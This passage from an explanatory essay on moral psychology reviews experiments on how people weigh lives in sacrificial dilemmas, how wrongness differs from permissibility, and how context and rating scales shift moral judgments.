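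| | Civilians supported the war | Basic version | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a compromise at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Always spared every civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Always saved the most lives | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Moved between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Few of the compromises look accidental. Of the people who compromised, 85 percent did so at least three times, and on average they chose an intermediate option in 58 percent of the scenarios that offered one.

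The 14 percent who always spared every civilian may include people with protected values, who follow an absolute rule against killing civilians. The study never offered more than seven soldiers saved per civilian killed, so someone who would have accepted eight gave the same answers as someone who would have accepted no number. The share who always refused also varied with whether the people at risk had consented to the war, so some people's rule, if they had one, depended on the circumstances.

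The researchers then tested whether each person's choices were consistent, using a test that economists apply to consumers. In one scenario, A could save seven million soldiers by killing two million civilians. In another, it could save six million soldiers by killing three million civilians. Suppose someone refuses to kill anyone in the first scenario but chooses to save all the soldiers in the second. Her first choice implies that she ranks sparing two million civilians above saving seven million soldiers, and therefore above saving six million. In the second scenario, she could have spared two million civilians and also saved two million soldiers, yet she preferred to save six million soldiers. That choice implies that she ranks saving six million soldiers above sparing two million civilians, which contradicts her first choice.

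People could contradict themselves in this way up to 152 times over the 21 scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random typically did so 61 times. Others, simulated to respond to the numbers as the real participants did on average but with no consistent ranking behind their answers, typically did so 45 times. In the basic version, 71 percent of the real participants never contradicted themselves, and neither did 59 percent of those who compromised.

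Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind unconsciously scores possible outcomes for rightness and picks the best one available. Doing this consciously would have meant keeping track of up to 435 comparisons by the end. The conclusion conflicts with Cushman and Greene's suggestion that the emotional prohibition on harm is not negotiable, so that no middle ground would feel right. Greene disputed the conclusion, and in *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argued that no version of his theory could explain consistent compromises.

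Consistency alone does not show that people weigh, as Guzmán and colleagues accept. Someone who always spares every civilian is perfectly consistent because she follows one rule. An inflexible rule can also produce consistent compromises, although Guzmán and colleagues think none could. Rounding aside, a person who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers never contradicts herself, since her choices are the ones that would maximize the product of the two numbers. The better evidence of weighing is that people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them, which someone who always saves half would not do.

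The choices also show only which outcome people rank highest, not whether they consider the others forbidden. A participant who thinks killing two million civilians is the right choice may think killing one million would be nearly as good, or may think any other number would be an atrocity. Consistency within one questionnaire also need not carry over to another. In six studies with 719 people in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that changing the form of the question can reverse which of two acts people judge worse.

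### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Guzmán and colleagues found that the average answers fitted a simple formula. With c for the millions of civilians spared and s for the millions of soldiers saved, it is approximately:

> rightness = √(α × c) + √((1 − α) × s)

The number α is the weight given to civilians' lives, and 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. It was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Because of the square roots, each additional life saved on one side adds less to the score than the one before, so balanced outcomes score well. In the scenario with four million civilians and six million soldiers, saving all the civilians scores 1.56, saving all the soldiers scores 1.53, and saving two million civilians and three million soldiers scores 2.19.

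However, this formula describes an average person, and the average could hide disagreement between participants, as it could in Peterson's map of acts. If half the participants had spared all four million civilians and the other half had saved all six million soldiers, the average answer would also have been two million civilians and three million soldiers. The same problem affects experiments that vary how many people a sacrifice would save.

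Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, described a man, Harry, who can stop a terrorist attack only if other people die. People rated whether he should go ahead, from −5 (confident he should not) to 5 (confident he should). The average was −2.2 when Harry would kill 99 people to save 100, 0.1 when he would kill one to save two, and 2.2 when he would kill one to save 100. The share of ratings above zero, meaning in favor, rose from 27 to 48 to 80 percent across these cases.

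Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, so people were not responding only to the number of lives gained. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the ratio at two lives saved for each one lost. They found that 49 percent of people were in favor of killing one, 48 percent of killing 10 and 59 percent of killing 100. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the ratio matters, though they acknowledge that a study of this size was designed to detect only fairly large effects.

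Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as *threshold deontology*, the view that killing is forbidden unless the consequences of not killing are bad enough. But a person who weighs lives, and counts killing someone as three times as bad as letting someone die, would also approve of a sacrifice only when it saved more than three people for each one killed, so the ratio is consistent with both views. The scale doesn't settle the question either, because it measures confidence. The researchers asked about confidence because many philosophers deny that acts can be more or less wrong. A rising average therefore shows that people are more confident in answering yes, not necessarily that they think the act is less wrong.

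If people respond to expected numbers, a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people should count the same as certainly killing one. In two further experiments, with 616 and 603 participants, someone could intercept a missile and save the people in a house, but only by endangering people in a field. The table shows the share of participants who would intercept it when the expected result was always five lives saved for one lost.

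| Chance of the uncertain outcome | Deaths uncertain, five certainly saved | One certainly dies, rescue uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 91% | 70% |
| 10% | 81% | 67% |
| 1% | 92% | 44% |

In the bottom row, the first figure is for a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people, and the second is for killing one person to get a 1 percent chance of saving 500. Risking deaths seemed about as acceptable as causing the same expected number for certain, but people were much less willing to kill for an unlikely rescue. An earlier set of experiments, *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021), suggests that judgments of harm also depend on more than expected deaths, because people judged equal increases in risk differently depending on how high the risk ended up.

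Each participant in the main experiments judged only one scenario, so the researchers could not see anyone change their mind. They infer that people have different thresholds. Suppose five people would kill one person to save at least 2, 5, 10, 50 and 1,000 others, respectively. As the number saved rises, the share in favor climbs steadily from zero to 100 percent, even though each person switches only once and none finds the act gradually less wrong. The answers would look the same if all five were weighing killing against the lives saved and each gave killing a different weight.

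The war study followed the same people across 21 scenarios, so it can show how each person's choices changed. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and in these the share who chose to save the most lives rose as each civilian's death saved more soldiers. Individuals could respond only by switching from one extreme to the other. When intermediate options were available, most people used them, and in the basic version 6 percent chose only the extremes and switched between them. Just over half of that 6 percent chose consistently, as people would if they switched at a fixed number of soldiers saved per civilian death. So most participants were not simple switchers, though a dilemma with only two options would have made them look that way.

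We can't generalize this to the footbridge case, because a country can drop fewer bombs, but pushing a man off a bridge is all or nothing. People who would compromise if they could may have a single switching point in such cases. That point could be where a forbidden act becomes permitted, or just where two quantities balance.

### A drop and a teaspoon

In the dilemmas about lives, the amount of harm clearly matters, but amount may matter less for other kinds of wrong. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, compared harms with violations of purity, such as sacrilege and sexual taboos. They suspected that purity violations work like contamination, where a trace can be enough to taint something. For example, many people would dislike wearing a sweater that had belonged to an unsavory person, even after a thorough wash.

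Across three experiments, 426 people rated, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong various acts were. The acts were written in pairs, with the same change in amount for both acts in a pair. In one pair, a character pricks a colleague with a knife and draws a single drop or a teaspoon of blood, and another pours a single drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink. In another pair, one person kills two or 50 deer while hunting, and another draws graffiti on two or 50 churches.

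| Experiment | Participants | Extra wrongness of the larger harm | Extra wrongness of the larger impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 (including tiny amounts) | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

The two kinds of wrong had similar average ratings, so the purity violations were not simply worse. Pilot data also counted against two other explanations, that people were judging the wrongdoer's character or that impurity provoked stronger feelings. But more impurity was still significantly worse than less in all three experiments, and Rottman and Young accept that the two kinds may differ only in quantity. It is also unclear whether impurity itself causes the difference. In the second experiment, amount mattered less for acts that people thought were more impure, but the third experiment did not replicate this.

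Each wrong was tested at only two amounts, neither of them zero. If someone rates a drop of urine at 70 and a teaspoon at 74, she may think the first drop does nearly all the damage, which is close to a category, or her ratings may rise slowly from nothing, which is a shallow scale. Two ratings are not enough to tell which. The steeper rise for harm is better evidence that degree matters there, since people already judged the smaller amount wrong and judged the larger one noticeably worse.

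Harms and purity violations overlap. On a scale of 0 to 100, people in the second experiment rated the purity violations 55 for harmfulness and the harms 51 for impurity. Amount can also make no difference to judgments that have little to do with bodily purity, as it did for people with a protected value for forests. A person may therefore judge injuries by their size but treat sacrilege or the loss of a forest as almost all or nothing.

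## Is an act forbidden once it is bad enough?

A person can weigh one wrong against another and still think that some acts are simply not allowed. The simplest theory that joins these two habits has one scale of badness with one line on it, and an act is forbidden if it lies beyond the line:

> x is forbidden if and only if b(x) > L

Here b(x) is how bad the act x is, and L is the line between allowed and forbidden acts. Suppose L is 10, parking across two spaces has a badness of 3, and slashing a stranger's tire has a badness of 40. The parking is inconsiderate but allowed, and the slashing is forbidden.

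The theory predicts that if slashing a tire is forbidden, every worse act is forbidden too. It also predicts that two equally bad acts are either both forbidden or both permitted, so as long as the line doesn't move, nothing can change whether an act is permitted without changing how bad it is. An act can get worse without changing category, since slashing four tires is worse than slashing one but no more forbidden. But near the line, a small change in badness should change some people's verdicts, because people probably draw the line in slightly different places. So when researchers average many people's answers, whatever makes a borderline act seem worse should also make it seem less permissible.

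### Different words, similar answers

If wrongness and permissibility both depend on badness, questions about them should get similar answers. O'Hara and colleagues compared moral words in a study of 740 participants and found that they did. People rated their agreement with statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9, and the average was 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.59 for "forbidden". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, cite the effect size as 0.019, so the choice of word accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. The choice mattered mainly in stories about disgusting eating and harmless taboo acts, and even there the average stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint.

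Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked whether different kinds of moral judgment depend on the same facts. In one of his eight settings, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Participants learned whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the heat would burn it, and whether it did. One group of 160 people rated how wrong her behavior was, and another 160 rated how much blame she deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings came from each fact.

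| Fact | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she thought she would cause harm | 62% | 50% |
| Whether she wanted to cause harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Cushman then asked other people about permissibility and punishment. Their judgments of permissibility, like those of wrongness, depended mainly on the beliefs and desires of the person who acted. Their judgments of punishment, like those of blame, also depended on the harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, restate the finding about wrongness in a review of how intentions and outcomes affect different moral judgments.

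The one-scale theory predicts this match between wrongness and permissibility, provided "badness" means how bad the act was given what the person believed. If it meant how bad the result was, an accidental burn would be about as forbidden as a deliberate one. But different people answered each question in Cushman's experiments, so nobody had to say whether an act could be wrong and still allowed.

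In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery asked the same people all the questions. In their story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and he drowns. Beth does the same, and her son is fine. In one experiment, 196 people each judged one mother, and in another, 95 people judged both. The type of question made a large difference in the first of these experiments (an effect size of 0.46), but the clearest gap was between punishment and the other three judgments. When people could compare a lucky and an unlucky person, the vast majority considered the two acts equally wrong and equally permissible.

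The evidence about wrongness and permissibility is mixed. In analyzing their first experiment, Kneer and Machery list the difference between the two as significant in one sentence and as not significant in the next. Malle (2021) reports in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, that the outcome affected permissibility less than it affected wrongness or blame.

### Legal and illegal versions of the same act

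Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suspected that "permissible" partly means "legal". They gave 660 online participants dilemmas in which someone could do a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm. Each person judged three versions of one dilemma. The act was legal in one version and carried four years in prison in another, and the third did not mention the law. Participants rated the act from 1 to 7 with six different terms, including "wrong" and "impermissible". Across all the terms, disapproval averaged 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal.

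Legal status affected every term, but its effect on "impermissible" (0.031) was nearly twice its effect on any other (0.015 to 0.018). The one-scale theory can explain the general shift, since breaking the law may make an act worse. It less easily explains why the law matters more for permissibility than for wrongness.

Still, this is weak evidence against it. The difference was small, and it disappeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analyzed the results by dilemma instead of by participant. Some participants may also have taken "impermissible" to mean "against the law". If so, we can learn little from their answers about whether *moral* permission depends on badness alone.

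### Wrong, but within your rights

Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, give a different explanation for why researchers had found so little difference between wrongness and permissibility. Most had used dilemmas that set one strict rule against another, where people who think an act breaks the rule that matters will call it both wrong and impermissible. They looked instead for *suberogatory* acts, which are bad to do but not forbidden.

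Dahl and colleagues reported judgments of this kind in 2020. As Murray and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read about people deciding whether to help someone. When helping demanded a lot of the helper and did little good, or when the two people had no relationship, 48 percent said that the person should not help but that it would be okay to. In one story, a person on crutches could help someone who had fallen over. Murray and colleagues object that "should not" may not have been a moral judgment here, since it is hard to see what would be morally wrong with a person on crutches offering help.

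For their own experiments, they adapted four stories from Julia Driver. In one, an airline's mistake has separated two newlyweds, and a passenger refuses to change seats so that they can sit together. In another, Jamie is the only compatible donor for a cousin with kidney failure and does not offer a kidney. In the other two, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing it will probably wake the neighbors, and a raffle winner claims a holiday she doesn't much want instead of letting the money go to hurricane relief. Each story also had a generous version in which, for example, the passenger moves or Jamie offers the kidney.

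Participants rated the acts on sliders from 0 to 100, running from bad to good, from impermissible to permissible and from optional to obligatory. Murray and colleagues then subtracted the average of all the ratings, which was 53.5 in the first experiment, so a negative score means bad or impermissible and a positive score means good or permissible. Because "bad" can describe things that have nothing to do with morality, a second version of the first experiment used "wrong" instead. The second and third experiments kept the story about the newlyweds and added two with more serious harm. In one, a woman wakes up in a hospital connected to an injured stranger and unplugs herself, although the stranger will probably die. In the other, a man refuses to share his well with a town during a drought.

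| Experiment | Participants | Bad or wrong | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, asking about "bad" | 311 | −17.1 | +8.6 |
| First, asking about "wrong" | 318 | −8.0 | +13.0 |
| Second, asking about "bad" | 316 | −16.1 | +14.3 |
| Third, asking about "wrong" | 237 | −8.3 | +23.0 |

In the fourth experiment, 256 people again judged the ungenerous acts wrong but permissible. Across 1,438 participants, the average answer was that these acts were on the wrong side of neutral but still allowed. People in the second experiment also thought the characters deserved blame, though those in the third were unsure.

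### Where the line lies

These ratings count against the view that every bad act is forbidden, but not against the one-scale theory, which doesn't require the line to be at the neutral point. The line can lie some way into the bad half of the scale:

> car theft · · · slashing a tire | refusing to change seats · · neutral · · changing seats

Refusing to change seats is then bad but permitted, like parking across two spaces. Across the two versions of the first experiment, the same acts scored about half as far below neutral for "wrong" as for "bad", as we would expect if "wrong" is a stronger word that applies further down the same scale. People also rated keeping the raffle prize and donating it as equally permissible, though they thought donating was better. We would expect this if both acts are on the permitted side of the line.

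To refute the theory, researchers would need to find an act that people allow and a milder one that they forbid. Suppose people think that refusing a dying cousin a kidney is worse than stealing a yogurt from the office fridge, but that only stealing the yogurt is forbidden. No threshold of badness could produce that result. Murray and colleagues could not have found such a reversal, because they chose situations where every option was plausibly permissible and included no petty thefts for comparison.

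A defender of the theory could reply that refusing the kidney is the less bad of the two because people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. But if every reason for permitting an act counts as making it less bad, the theory can never turn out false. To test it, researchers have to measure badness separately from permissibility.

Murray and colleagues mention another possible reversal. People tend to think that someone who must choose between one death and five should save the five, but also that nobody is entitled to kill a person. If killing the one is right but impermissible, and letting the five die is permitted, then the better option is the forbidden one. In Murray and colleagues' own tests of sacrificial dilemmas, however, judgments of badness and permissibility did not diverge.

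### An average that nobody holds

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring categories from ratings on a continuous scale. They are also mostly averaging those ratings, and an average can come out as "wrong but permissible" even if no individual thinks so. Suppose ten people judge the passenger who refuses to change seats, with 50 as the neutral point:

| | Rightness | Permissibility |
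|---|---|---|
| Six people | 40 | 45 |
| Four people | 55 | 100 |
| Average | 46 | 67 |

On average, people judged the refusal wrong but permissible. However, six of the ten thought it slightly wrong and slightly impermissible, and the other four thought it right and entirely permissible.

I made up these numbers to produce this result, and many of the real participants may well have thought the refusal was both wrong and allowed. But because everyone answered both questions, counting the people who gave that combination of answers would have been more informative. Nichols and Mallon's results for the virus case do let us calculate a minimum for that count.

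In the first experiment, the neutral point was 3.5 points above the middle of the slider, so an act could get a slightly negative score even if people had placed it slightly on the good side. This makes little difference to a score of −17.1. But if the neutral point was similarly high in the version that asked about "wrong", a score of −8.0 would mean people placed the acts only about 4.5 points below the middle of a 100-point slider, which is not strong condemnation.

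### Rights and character

The better evidence against a single scale is that permissibility and wrongness may have different causes, so something could make an act more permissible without making it less bad. In their third experiment, Murray and colleagues also asked people whether each character had the right to act as they did. The more strongly people thought so, the more permissible they rated the act, even when the analysis adjusted for how wrong and blameworthy they thought it was (coefficient 4.21, 95 percent confidence interval 2.75 to 5.68). This link was stronger for the ungenerous acts. After a similar adjustment, judgments about rights had no detectable link to judgments of wrongness (coefficient −0.22).

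In the fourth experiment, participants judged instead whether a good or a bad person would do such a thing. These judgments of character predicted judgments of wrongness (7.50) but did not clearly predict judgments of permissibility (1.48, interval −0.94 to 3.90). Murray and colleagues conclude that permissibility reflects what people are entitled to do, while wrongness reflects the character they show in doing it. On their view, we can ask the passenger to move and blame her for refusing, but we cannot demand that she move.

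The finding about character is compatible with a single scale of badness. If selfishness makes a refusal worse, and worse acts are less permissible, then selfishness affects permissibility only through badness. The analysis held people's ratings of wrongness constant, and the single-scale theory predicts that character makes no further difference to permissibility among equally wrong acts.

The finding about rights is harder to explain away, because it suggests that of two equally wrong acts, the one a person has a right to do is more permissible. But "Does she have the right to do this?" and "Is it permissible for her to do this?" are nearly the same question. Participants always answered the question about rights second, so they may have tried to make their answers consistent. Murray and colleagues also did not vary the characters' rights, though they recommend doing so in future work.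 In the newlyweds story, for example, the passenger could be in the seat she booked or in one she took by mistake. If people thought her refusal equally rude in both cases but permissible only in the first, the difference would have to come from her right to the seat.

Wrongness and permissibility were related in these experiments too. In the third, people who rated an act as more permissible also tended to rate it as more right, even when the analysis adjusted for the other judgments.

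### Yes-or-no questions on a sliding scale

Malle thinks researchers have often missed differences between moral judgments because of how they asked about them. He divides moral judgments into four classes.

| Class | Typical words | What people usually judge | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | bad, negative | anything, including accidents | yes |
| Norm judgments | permissible, forbidden, obligatory | deliberate acts, usually beforehand | mostly no |
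| Wrongness judgments | morally wrong, immoral | deliberate acts, usually afterwards | often no |
| Blame judgments | blame, reproach | a person, for an act or an accident | yes |

An accident, such as breaking a leg, can be bad without being wrong. An act can also be generally forbidden without being wrong in a particular case, because people consider the person's reasons when they judge whether an act is wrong. In Malle's example, a father hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

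Malle's evidence that permissibility has no degrees comes from a one-billion-word collection of American English. "Bad" occurs there 216 times more often in phrases that express degree, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", than in phrases that don't. For "permissible" and other words for norms, the ratio is only between 0.2 and 1.5. His earlier ranking of words for norms doesn't contradict this, because it showed only that the words differ in strength. The case that wrongness has no degrees is weaker, because "very wrong" is ordinary English and Malle says only that people often treat wrongness as categorical.

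If permissibility is a yes-or-no matter, participants who have to rate it from 1 to 7 must answer a different question, perhaps how bad the act is. Ratings of wrongness and permissibility would then look alike because both measured something else. Malle adds that the studies that found little difference between the two asked about acts that had already happened, while people normally use "permissible" before an act, to tell someone what they may do. Participants in those studies might also have answered the question about permission as though it were about wrongness.

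Murray and colleagues reply that they found differences even though they described past acts and used sliders, so sliders don't always hide the distinction. But it is unclear what a permissibility score of 62 out of 100 means, and their results suggest that such scores depend on how the slider is labeled. In the second experiment, the middle of the slider meant "neither permissible nor impermissible", and people rated the generous acts about 19 points more permissible than the ungenerous ones. In the third, the middle meant "unsure" or "not a clear case", and the gap for the same stories was 3.65 points and not statistically significant. The samples also differed, so the label may not be the reason. Still, a slider with "unsure" in the middle may partly measure how confident people are that an act is allowed.

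Malle also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about a version of the trolley case. In one group, 65 percent said that flipping the switch was permissible. Another group learned that someone had flipped it, and 49 percent said that this was morally wrong. If everything wrong were impermissible, no more than about 35 percent should have called it wrong. Assuming the two groups were alike, at least 14 percent of people would call the act both permissible and wrong.

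Even this is compatible with one scale, if "wrong" applies from a lower point on it than "impermissible". The reasons people gave are harder to reconcile with one scale. They mostly explained permissibility by good or bad consequences, but they explained wrongness more often by norms and what the person had in mind. This conflicts with Cushman's finding that both judgments depend mainly on beliefs and desires, though the reasons people give may not be what led to their judgments. The two groups also heard about the act at different times, so we can't tell whether the word or the timing made the difference.

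Malle recommends comparing judgments that an act is wrong with judgments that it is not allowed, while varying when people judge and how they answer. In the story of the newlyweds, some people would hear about the passenger before she decides, and others after she has refused. Half of each group would answer yes or no to whether she may refuse and whether refusing is wrong, and the other half would rate both on a slider. If the two judgments differ more in the yes-or-no answers than in the slider ratings, then rating scales have obscured a real difference between "wrong" and "not allowed".

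## Does the line between permitted and forbidden stay in one place?

The one-scale theory treats each person's line as fixed, so if slashing a stranger's tire is over the line today, it always will be. Rehren (2020) notes in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that people often regard stability over time as characteristic of moral judgment, but few studies have tested whether it is. Asking someone the same questions twice is only part of such a test. If she gives the same answers in January and June, her line may be fixed, or her answers may match because she judged the same list of acts both times. A test also needs to change the other acts on the list and see whether her answers change.

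### The same misdeed in different company

The psychologist Allen Parducci reported in 1968 that people rated the same misdeed more leniently when it appeared among worse ones. His explanation is *range-frequency theory*. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, describes the theory as saying that people judge something by combining where it lies between the lowest and highest examples they have met (its range position) with how it ranks among all the examples (its frequency position).

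Suppose people rate how bad acts are from 1 to 7 and give the two comparisons equal weight:

> rating = 1 + 6 × (r + m) / 2

Here r is the act's distance from the mildest act on the list, divided by the distance between the mildest and the worst, and m is the share of the other acts that are milder. The table applies the formula to slashing a tire, which has a badness of 40 on each of three invented lists.

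| Badness of the five acts on the list | r | m | Rating of slashing a tire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 100 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 4.45 |
| 0, **40**, 60, 80, 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.95 |
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.65 |

The first two lists have the same mildest and worst acts, but slashing a tire ranks fourth on one and second on the other, which lowers its rating by a point and a half. The third list differs from the first only in its worst act. Because nothing on the third list is worse than 50, slashing a tire is close to the top of the range and gets a higher rating.

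If a person forbids everything she would rate above 4, the middle of the scale, she will forbid slashing a tire when she reads the first or third list and allow it when she reads the second. But her line may not be the middle of the scale. A scale that runs from wrong to right has a neutral point, where an act is neither. Marsh and Parducci (1978), in *Natural anchoring at the neutral point of category rating scales*, considered the idea that such a point may be naturally anchored. If it is, adding worse acts to a list can move a misdeed closer to neutral but never past it. Slashing a tire would be 80 percent of the way from neutral to the worst act on the third list and 40 percent of the way on the other two, and it would be wrong on all three.

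Even if the neutral point is fixed, the line between permitted and forbidden could still move. If some acts are bad but allowed, like refusing to change seats for the newlyweds, the line lies somewhere below neutral, where ratings can stretch and shrink. Researchers therefore can't tell from ratings alone whether the line moves, and have to ask people what they would allow.

### When unethical proposals become rare

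In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked, yes or no, whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. Judgments of whether computer-generated faces were threatening shifted in the same way when threatening faces became rare.

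In the last of their seven studies, the researchers turned to ethics. They wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on human volunteers and had 361 people recruited online rate whether such experiments should be allowed, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). They then chose 273 proposals and sorted them by average rating:

| Kind | Average rating | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | above 6 | 113 | Volunteers list the cities they would most like to visit |
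| Ambiguous | above 4, up to 6 | 80 | Volunteers get a plant as a remedy for itching, but it causes itching |
| Unethical | 4 or below | 80 | Volunteers lick frozen human feces |

Eighty-four Harvard students played reviewers on an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals, one at a time. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4 percent. Over the last 72 proposals, these students would have seen about three unethical ones, compared with 24 for the first group.

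Levari and colleagues compared students' first 48 decisions with their last 48. Students who saw a steady share of unethical proposals were as likely to reject an ambiguous one at the end as at the beginning, but those who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected ambiguous ones more often at the end. The difference between the groups was clear (an interaction coefficient of 5.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.09 to 7.10), but that coefficient doesn't translate easily into a number of extra rejections.

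A replication gives a better idea of the size of the shift. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, gave the same task to 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. In the first 48 trials, 33 percent of the young adults would not allow a proposal with an ethicality of about 33 percent on the earlier raters' scale. By the last 48, when unethical proposals had become rare, they were evenly split on such a proposal. The shift was substantial, but it did not turn nearly universal acceptance into nearly universal rejection.

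Range-frequency theory predicts this result. When unethical proposals disappear, a larger share of the remaining ones are milder than the itching plant proposal, so it ranks higher and looks worse. The theory also suggests that making the few remaining unethical proposals much worse would stop the shift, because the range would grow and the ambiguous proposals would fall back toward the harmless end. On the first invented list, replacing the worst act with one of badness 200 lowers the rating of slashing a tire from 4.45 to 3.85. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari found in a later paper that widening the range reduced or removed the effect.

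### Has the person's standard changed?

A student who rejects more proposals at the end may have adopted a stricter standard, or her recent experience may only be nudging each decision. Devine and colleagues used a model by Robert Wilson that works in the second way. In simplified form, it is:

> chance of rejecting = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
>
> z = standing bias + pull of this proposal + pull of past proposals + pull of past answers

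People tend to judge a proposal in contrast to earlier ones, so it seems more acceptable after a run of terrible ones. Past answers have the opposite effect, because people tend to repeat them. Suppose a person's standing bias, the pull of an ambiguous proposal and the pull of her past answers add up to zero. If recent unethical proposals contribute −1, the chance that she rejects the ambiguous proposal is 27 percent. Once unethical proposals become rare and their contribution fades to zero, the chance rises to 50 percent, though her bias and her response to the proposal itself have not changed.

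The model fits one of the findings about age. When judging dots, older adults repeated their earlier answers more than young adults did, and their concept of blue shifted less. In the ethics task, the shift was not statistically significant for older adults, but the model showed no notable difference in repetition between the age groups, so repetition doesn't explain that result. Devine and colleagues point out that older adults took about 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal. The longer gap may have weakened the influence of earlier proposals, or the older adults may have been making more effort to judge accurately.

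Either explanation would limit what the experiment implies about everyday morality, where people may go days or months between judging serious wrongs. The experiment's result would matter more for people who judge many cases in a row, such as members of real ethics boards or raters who mark AI answers safe or unsafe.

Levari and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they warned participants about it, and when they told them to be consistent and paid them for it. But they tried these measures only with colored dots. A reviewer who knows that her standards may drift can write down a rule, such as "no lying about physical effects", and check each proposal against it, which is hard to do with a shade of purple. They also tested the reverse case only with dots. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of them blue. If the same is true of ethics, a reviewer who reads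 mostly terrible proposals will approve some that she would otherwise have stopped.

Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is general. They cite research that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and they suspect that what people have learned from their culture affects whether a category shifts. Strong moral convictions might also keep some lines in place. The students' judgments shifted on ambiguous proposals, and nothing in the results suggests that they changed their minds about listing cities or licking feces.

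Whether a shift is a mistake depends on the concept. Levari and colleagues describe a shopper who sensibly starts to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer who starts to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls has made an error. Sinhababu's comparison of "right" with "hot" implies that the moral line can reasonably move, as the line for ripeness does. That is hard to accept for an ethics board, because the itching plant does a volunteer the same harm however few worse proposals the board has seen that month.

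### A prank and a war crime

Comparing ratings from different groups of people can produce stranger results. In nine experiments, *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) found that people could seem to judge a humiliating prank as at least as immoral as an internationally recognized war crime involving murder. Chituc, a cognitive scientist at Yale, wrote in a summary of the project (2025) that ordinary ratings showed the war crime to be worse only when the same people rated both acts. He compared this to someone saying he has a small house and a big dog, which nobody takes to mean that the dog is larger than the house.

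In a hypothetical example, one group reads only about the prank, compares it with other pranks, and rates its immorality at 80 out of 100. Another group reads only about the murder, compares it with other war crimes, some of which killed thousands, and rates it at 75. The prank's average is higher, although everyone in both groups would call the murder far worse if asked to compare the two. The participants have made no mistake, but the researcher makes one by treating 80 and 75 as points on the same scale.

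The proposed remedy is *magnitude estimation*, a method from the study of sensation in which people judge things in proportion to a stated benchmark. If both groups are told that stealing a wallet counts as 10, someone who thinks the prank is twice as bad gives it 20, and someone who thinks the murder is fifty times as bad gives it 500. In the experiments, the absurd order disappeared with this method, and Chituc reports that it made no difference whether people judged the acts together or separately.

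Magnitude estimation gives every group the same comparison and removes the scale's upper limit, so a war crime and a prank no longer have to fit within the same 100 points. The numbers aren't exact, since an answer of 500 may mean little more than "enormously worse", but even a rough multiple is enough to separate the two acts.

The second case study concerns *moral luck*, the question of whether people should judge someone more harshly because of a result she did not control. In Kneer and Machery's example, two mothers each leave a child beside a full bath. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* re-examined a recent study of moral luck and found that using magnitude estimation instead of a conventional rating scale supported essentially the opposite conclusion.

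The choice of scale could matter so much because a scale can hide a real difference between judgments or create a false one. Suppose people who read about the drowned child compare the mother with other parents whose carelessness was fatal, while people who read about the unharmed child compare that mother with parents who made minor slips. Both groups might choose 60 even though they judge the mothers differently. Or, if a death in the story leads people to choose high numbers, the two mothers will get different ratings even if people would say that both were equally careless and equally wrong compared with a thief.

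### Judging the worse act first

Context still affects judgments when the same people judge both acts, because the order matters. In seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, *Reluctance to Downplay* found that people who judged the lesser of two wrongs first readily condemned the greater one more strongly. Those who judged the greater wrong first distinguished less between the two, and often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, though it was plainly less bad.

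Geiser (2022) reports the same pattern in prison sentences. The cases included punching an elderly man and attacking him with a knife, and participants chose more similar sentences when they judged the greater wrong first. A year in prison is the same length for everyone, so differences in how people read the labels on a rating scale cannot fully explain this result.

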